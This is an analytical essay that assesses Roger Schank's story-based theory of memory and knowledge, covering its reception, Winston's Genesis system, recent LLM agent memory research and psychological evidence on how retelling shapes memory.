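A large language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Its parameters normally stay fixed after training, so conversations don't change them. Developers who want an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks) to remember its past therefore usually add a separate memory.

*Memento* (2025) describes an agent based explicitly on case-based reasoning. Its memory, M, is a bank of cases, each consisting of a past situation, the action the agent took, and the reward that followed. In a new situation s, the agent retrieves a case c, and the language model then chooses an action a in light of both. The probability of an action is therefore a sum over all the stored cases:

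P(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

Here μ is the probability of retrieving a case, and p is the probability that the model takes the action once it has that case. These two factors correspond to finding a case and adapting it, both of which ASK TOM left to its user.

*Amory* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system closer to Schank's idea of stories. A language model sorts a long conversation into narratives, each with characters, a headline and dated events. When the user says something new, the model adds it to an existing narrative or starts another. Once nothing has been added to a narrative for a while, the model groups its recent events into subplots and rewrites the headline if it no longer covers them. To answer a question, the model reads the headlines and characters and picks the events most likely to help.

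Zhou and colleagues tested Amory on questions about ten sets of long conversations. They ran every method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and used another language model to judge the answers. Amory got 87.7% right, compared with 59.9% for Mem0, a widely used memory system, and 86.1% for a model that reread the whole conversation each time. Amory also took about half as long to answer as the rereading model.

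Amory keeps a separate store of facts that don't belong to any narrative, which Schank and Abelson would have thought unnecessary. The store made little difference, since the system scored 86.3% with the narratives alone. But the questions were about what people had said in the conversations, so good results show that the headlines work as labels. They don't show that one story would remind the system of a very different one.

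Other researchers have looked at that kind of reminding. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) gives the example of two stories that illustrate the saying that every cloud has a silver lining. In one, someone misses a train but meets a dear friend, and in the other, someone gets injured but comes back stronger. The study found that models succeed more often when their internal representations line up the corresponding parts of two stories, even if the stories share few words. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which models did well when the analogous story was also similar on the surface, but struggled when the likeness was hidden. Those models are now old, and the benchmark gave them the candidate stories, whereas Abelson had to find the haircut among everything he remembered.

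Agents can also do worse when they reuse memories too literally. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents on 134 simulated household tasks. The smaller of two models completed 72.4% of them with no memory of past tasks, 20.1% with full records of earlier successes, and 81.3% when the researchers' system adapted those memories to the new task. The larger model completed 87.3%, 69.4% and 93.3% under the same conditions. The improvement of adapted memories over no memory was statistically significant only for the larger model, but the harm from raw records was large for both. This supports Schank's decision to list data manipulation separately from data finding, since a relevant case can be worse than none if the agent copies it.

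An agent's own experience can also mislead it when the world changes. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where their earlier experience had gone out of date. The agents succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves, and 88% of the time when they were instead given a handwritten history that included checking the result. They copied the habit of checking. They checked their first change in 84% of runs with that history, compared with 30% after their own earlier task. In Schank's theory, learning starts when an expectation fails, but an agent that never checks the result won't find out that its expectation failed.

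None of these papers applies Schank's two tests, so any verdict is an inference. Today's leading language models probably pass the reply test in ordinary conversation. They have learned from far more than 10,000 stories, and if someone complains about an overcooked steak, they can readily offer a story about another person who asked for something unusual and got the ordinary version. That counts as understanding by the standard in the 1995 essay, which requires only an apt reply. Anyone who thinks this makes understanding too easy disagrees with that standard.

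Nobody writes indexes into a language model by hand, so it doesn't fail the index test for the same reason as SPIEL. But a model without a separate memory doesn't file its new experiences. An agent with a memory like Amory's does file them, under headlines that it writes and revises itself. Its designers chose the form of those headlines, but Schank allows for a shared method, so such an agent seems to pass the test as he worded it.

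It may still fall short of the learning machine he wanted, because an agent can make its own indexes and still get worse with experience. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents can damage useful memories by rewriting them after every interaction, and recommends keeping records of particular episodes separate from the general lessons drawn from them.

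## How was the book received, and does the evidence support it?

*Publishers Weekly* called Schank's book "often intriguing, if overstated". The reviewer mentioned his plans for machines that are interesting to talk to, but gave more space to his advice for living. In the reviewer's summary, Schank says that people too often see their lives through ready-made stories that hide their actual situation, and that they grow by getting past the myths about themselves that they learned from parents, teachers and friends. Northwestern University Press advertised the paperback with a line from the *New York Times Book Review*, "an impressive book and fun to read", which doesn't show what that reviewer thought of the argument.

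Literary scholars also responded to the book. David Herman reviewed Schank for the journal *SubStance* in 1996, and Gary Saul Morson pointed out in his foreword to the paperback that Schank has no notion of genre. This is a gap in the theory, because listeners use genre to decide what to do with a story. The same events may call for one lesson in a joke and another in a news report, but an index made of theme, goal, plan, result and lesson doesn't include genre.

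The warmest review came from software engineering. In Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*, Ian Alexander (2002) credits Schank with helping to revive casuistry, the old practice of reasoning from cases, against a tradition going back to Aristotle that treats reasoning as the use of rules. Alexander concludes that even experts cannot give developers precise rules for what a program should do, so developers should collect stories about what people actually do at work. This is sensible advice, but it depends on what people can put into words, and they may know rules they can't state.

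### From the book to narrative AI

By 1990 most AI researchers had lost interest in stories. Mateas and Sengers (1998), in *Narrative Intelligence*, write that the Yale programs fell out of favour because each needed so much handwritten knowledge that it worked only in a narrow subject, and because researchers turned to problems with clear, measurable results when funding dried up in the "AI winter". Schank's way of working did not suit this change. He and Christopher Riesbeck had written in 1981 that their theories were never complete enough for a decisive test, and that each program mainly showed them what to concentrate on in the next one.

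A loose circle at the MIT Media Lab, led by Michael Travers and Marc Davis, later revived the subject under the name "narrative intelligence". They drew on drama, literary theory and the psychologist Jerome Bruner, who argued that people make sense of what others do by fitting it into a narrative. Mateas and Sengers cite *Tell Me a Story* for the idea that an artificial agent modelled on human intelligence should also use narrative. They cite it alongside Kerstin Dautenhahn's work on agents with autobiographies.

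Much of the other research in their survey depends on only part of Schank's thesis. Designers of interfaces and interactive drama gave their programs a narrative form because people find it easy to follow. That could work even if the programs had no memory for stories.

In *The Genesis Enterprise* (2018), the MIT AI researcher Patrick Winston and his co-author Holmes defend Winston's "Strong Story Hypothesis", which holds that the ability to tell, understand and recombine stories separates human intelligence from that of other primates. They praise Schank and his students as pioneers and list *Tell Me a Story* among the works they build on. WKNO's *Are Stories a Key to Human Intelligence* (2016) connects the book with Winston's hypothesis and with Mark Riedl's proposal to teach machines social norms through stories. It adds that some forms of intelligence may not involve stories.

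Winston's program, Genesis, reads stories of up to about 100 sentences that a person has rewritten in simple English. It translates them into descriptions of events and relations and applies common-sense rules. For instance, one summary of *Macbeth* never gives Macduff's reason for killing Macbeth. Genesis has a rule that a person may kill someone who has angered them, so it links the killing to Macbeth's earlier offence. It also searches for larger patterns such as revenge or a Pyrrhic victory, which resemble Schank's story skeletons.

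Winston and Holmes say they differ from Schank because they keep a library of stories, while he kept a library of scripts. That describes his earlier program SAM well enough, but by *Tell Me a Story* Schank had also put stories at the centre of memory. They differ more clearly in how they define a story. Winston and Holmes's system, Genesis, accepts any suitably connected set of events, with or without a point, while Schank requires a result or a lesson.

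Genesis also shows that a story-based system may need much more than stories. Winston and Holmes gave it about 100 common-sense rules, such as "If x harms y, then x angers y", which is a general fact not tied to any particular story. Their colleague Zhutian Yang took about 100 statements about killing from ConceptNet, a large database of common-sense knowledge, and turned roughly half into usable rules, but adding them made no important difference to how Genesis handled its test stories.

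So Genesis did a lot with a small amount of general knowledge, at least on stories the researchers had adapted for it. It could not read stories as people normally write them, which is why Winston and Holmes call their results illustrations rather than demonstrations.

### "Certainly wrong"

The sharpest dispute was over the 1995 essay. Twelve commentaries followed it in the same volume. The psychologist William Brewer wrote in the title of his that it is "certainly wrong" to assert that stories represent essentially all human knowledge and memory. Stephen Read and Lynn Miller were more sympathetic. In their title, they called stories fundamental to meaning and memory and asked whether, for social creatures, it could be otherwise. The two titles are compatible, since stories could be fundamental to memory without making up all of it. Schank and Abelson called their reply "So all knowledge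 isn't stories?", which sounds at least partly like a concession.

Other commentators were more interested in using the theory than in judging it. John Holmes and Sandra Murray, for example, applied story skeletons to what people remember about their close relationships. A reviewer in *Minds and Machines*, quoted by the publisher of Schank and Abelson's volume, was impressed by the range of the commentators' own research programmes.

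Brewer's conclusion hardly needs outside evidence, because Schank and Abelson's essay already contains much of the case for it. They distinguish a "very strong" position, that all knowledge is stories, from a merely "strong" one, and then go through the kinds of knowledge that don't look like stories.

Word meanings are the biggest problem for the very strong position. If every word were a story, people would have to understand a sentence by combining the stories of its words, and Schank and Abelson call that view unsupportable. They accept that vocabulary is "essentially semantic". To soften this concession, they imagine a college that forbids its members to say more than one word at a time. One academic says "Revolution!", another says "French", and a third says "Cahiers", meaning the lists of complaints that ordinary people sent in during the French Revolution. Each word calls up a story,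 but the academics can do this only because they already know what the words mean.

They make the same move with numbers. When a colleague remarked to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan that his taxi had the dull number 1729, Ramanujan answered at once that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways:

1729 = 1³ + 12³ = 9³ + 10³

The anecdote about Ramanujan and 1729 is a good story, but it depends on what he knew about the number, and that knowledge is not a story. Schank and Abelson concede that people have arithmetical knowledge that has little to do with stories, but reply that it seldom comes up in social life.

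Schank and Abelson don't even look for a story behind grammar. English speakers say "I can hardly wait" but not "I can wait hardly", although "I can walk slowly" is fine. Schank and Abelson admit that they don't know the rule and don't much care. In their view, grammar only carries the message, as a microphone carries a speech. That may be a good reason to find grammar dull, but it is no reason to deny that speakers know it, and the original claim was about what people know.

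### A theory of knowledge or of conversation?

In their summary, Schank and Abelson restate the thesis with two qualifications. They limit it to "the social functions of knowledge", and they count as knowledge both the stories themselves and the mental machinery that people use to follow, recall and tell them. Within those limits, they think, people know almost nothing else.

The machinery has to include vocabulary, grammar and, judging by Genesis, many general facts about what makes people angry. Counting all of that as machinery makes the thesis much easier to accept but also much weaker. The phrase about social functions then excludes knowledge that people have but don't discuss. Schank and Abelson correctly observe that people don't discuss elegant grammatical regularities at family dinners or on golf courses, but people still use grammar whenever they talk there.

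One of Schank and Abelson's examples could have been a proper test. A stranger asks a passerby the way to a health food store, and she tells him to continue west on Main Street, bear left at the junction and look for a shopping center. Schank and Abelson think she is "arguably" narrating her experience of the trip rather than consulting a mental map. But if Main Street is closed and she can work out a detour she has never taken or heard about, she has no trip to narrate and must be using what she knows about how the streets connect. Most people who know a town well can probably do this.

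The evidence on beliefs supports the theory better, though unevenly. In Abelson's interviews about extrasensory perception, one woman described a feeling of foreboding at noon, a minute after a crane had toppled and killed her husband. He was working two short blocks from her office, so she may have heard the crash. By contrast, Schank and Abelson say that the believers in God they knew mostly answered that there must be a God, or that everyone in the family believed and they had never questioned it. To their credit, Schank and Abelson report this even though it doesn't suit their theory.

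They also ask whether the belief or the story comes first, and decide that the order makes no difference for their purposes, because the two end up "packaged together" in memory. This is fair if the theory is about conversation, since the widow will tell the story about the crane either way when someone raises the subject. But the order matters a good deal for a theory of knowledge. If she already believed in such powers and uses her husband's death to defend the belief, then the story is evidence for the belief and the belief doesn't consist of it. Schank and Abelson themselves cite research suggesting that people often lack access to the real reasons for what they do.

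After the concessions, the remaining theory is mostly about conversation. It still includes one substantial claim about memory, that telling someone about an experience changes what the teller remembers of it.

### What telling does to memory

The psychologist Robert Zajonc published an early experiment on this in 1960. His subjects heard an ambiguous description of a person's character. He told some that more information would follow and others that they would have to describe the person to someone else. Those who expected to describe the person remembered the description in a more organised way, with fewer inconsistencies, but both groups remembered the same number of facts. Schank and Abelson think tellers condense, so they would have expected better organisation and fewer facts. The result supports only the first of these. The experiment also tests their theory indirectly, because the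 subjects were preparing to describe a stranger, and the effect came from expecting to tell, whether or not they did.

Lassiter, Pezzo and Apple came closer in 1993, in an experiment that Schank and Abelson describe. All the participants heard the same story, but only some had the chance to tell it. A week later, those who had not told it remembered the facts better. Lassiter attributed this to the Zeigarnik effect, the supposed tendency of unfinished tasks to stay on people's minds. Boniger, Brannon and Brock doubted that the effect was real, and objected that the tellers had told their story to a computer.

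If the result holds, it fits Schank's view that a told version pushes out details. It is harder to reconcile with the book's stronger claim that people have to tell an experience to remember it. He could answer that the test counted facts, while his theory is about whether the events stay connected. Testing that would require measuring the connections, but Schank and Abelson say only that tests of this idea would be worthwhile. They suggest an experiment in which each person prepares two stories but tells only one, and add that to their knowledge nobody had tried it. So in 1995 they had no direct test to support the example of the man whose memory of a day of errands becomes disconnected because he doesn't tell anyone about it.

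They also draw on older research. Frederic Bartlett in 1932, and Gordon Allport and Leo Postman in 1945, found that people smooth out confusing details and embellish striking ones when they retell stories. This solidly supports the claim that stories get simpler and neater. But in Allport and Postman's rumour study, each person passed the story to the next, so the study can't show what happens in the memory of one person who tells the same story repeatedly.

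People who can speak only with great effort after brain damage has impaired their language also struggle to recount their past, but their memory of it seems otherwise largely intact. Existing memories therefore don't appear to depend on being able to tell them fluently, though earlier tellings might still have shaped them.

The most interesting evidence comes from children, because they have to learn how to tell stories. Schank and Abelson rely on the developmental psychologist Katherine Nelson, who argued in 1993 that autobiographical memory is a social invention. Children of two or three can recall recent events, but as adults they will remember almost nothing from that age. According to Nelson, a young child may remember a single event for up to six months, but then forgets it unless something similar happens. Parents change this by talking about the past with their children, who learn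 from these conversations what is worth remembering and how to tell it.

The evidence for Nelson's account was thin, as Schank and Abelson acknowledge. In an unpublished dissertation, Tessler found that the way mothers and children talked during a museum visit correlated strongly with what the children later remembered seeing. But this may be because children with good memories are easier to talk to. Nelson also predicted that deaf children of hearing parents would develop autobiographical memory more slowly, but nobody had yet tested that.

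Nelson's work also poses a problem for the wider thesis. Three-year-olds who soon forget particular events can already describe what usually happens in a familiar routine, such as a trip to the grocery store. Schank and Abelson find Nelson's position "strikingly consistent" with their own, and it does agree with theirs about the social origins of storytelling. But it also suggests something about what knowledge consists of, which is that general knowledge can outlast the stories it came from, or depend on very few.

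In research on child witnesses, Stephen Ceci and Maggie Bruck reported that preschool children whom adults question repeatedly may come to give a false account, and then often keep it and repeat it to other adults as true. This supports the idea that a listener can shape what a teller remembers. But these children are under far more pressure than people in ordinary conversation and, if Nelson is right, are still learning what a memory is.

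### Facts, good stories and remindings

The amnesia cases that Schank and Abelson found inconclusive include patients who remember everything before a certain date and nothing after it. That pattern fits a memory made of episodes, but it would also fit an injury that stopped a patient from forming new memories of any kind.

Semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and general facts, is harder to reconcile with Schank's account. Patients also lose much of their memory for their own lives, which suggests that remembering an event draws on general knowledge, whereas Schank held that general knowledge comes from remembered events. The disease might damage both directly, but that would mean general knowledge and memory for events are separate.

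Schank and Abelson say that good stories are easier to remember than abstract rules. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that memory is built out of stories, just as the ease of remembering rhymes doesn't show that memory is built out of rhymes.

The theory depends on reminding more than on anything else. Schank and Abelson propose to study it by asking people what an event has in common with the one it reminded them of. One of their own remindings doesn't fit the theory very well. While they were writing about the joke in which prisoners call out numbers, one of them happened to choose 42 as an example, and the other thought of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which a computer works for millions of years on the meaning of life and prints out "Forty-two". The two stories share a number, but no goal, plan or lesson that would explain why one led to the other.

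People can be reminded in both ways, and a collection of good examples cannot show which is more common. The steak and the haircut were memorable because the link between them was so unexpected, and anyone collecting remindings is likely to write down a pair like that and ignore the dull ones. The collection also leaves out every occasion when a story with the right lesson was in memory but never came to mind.
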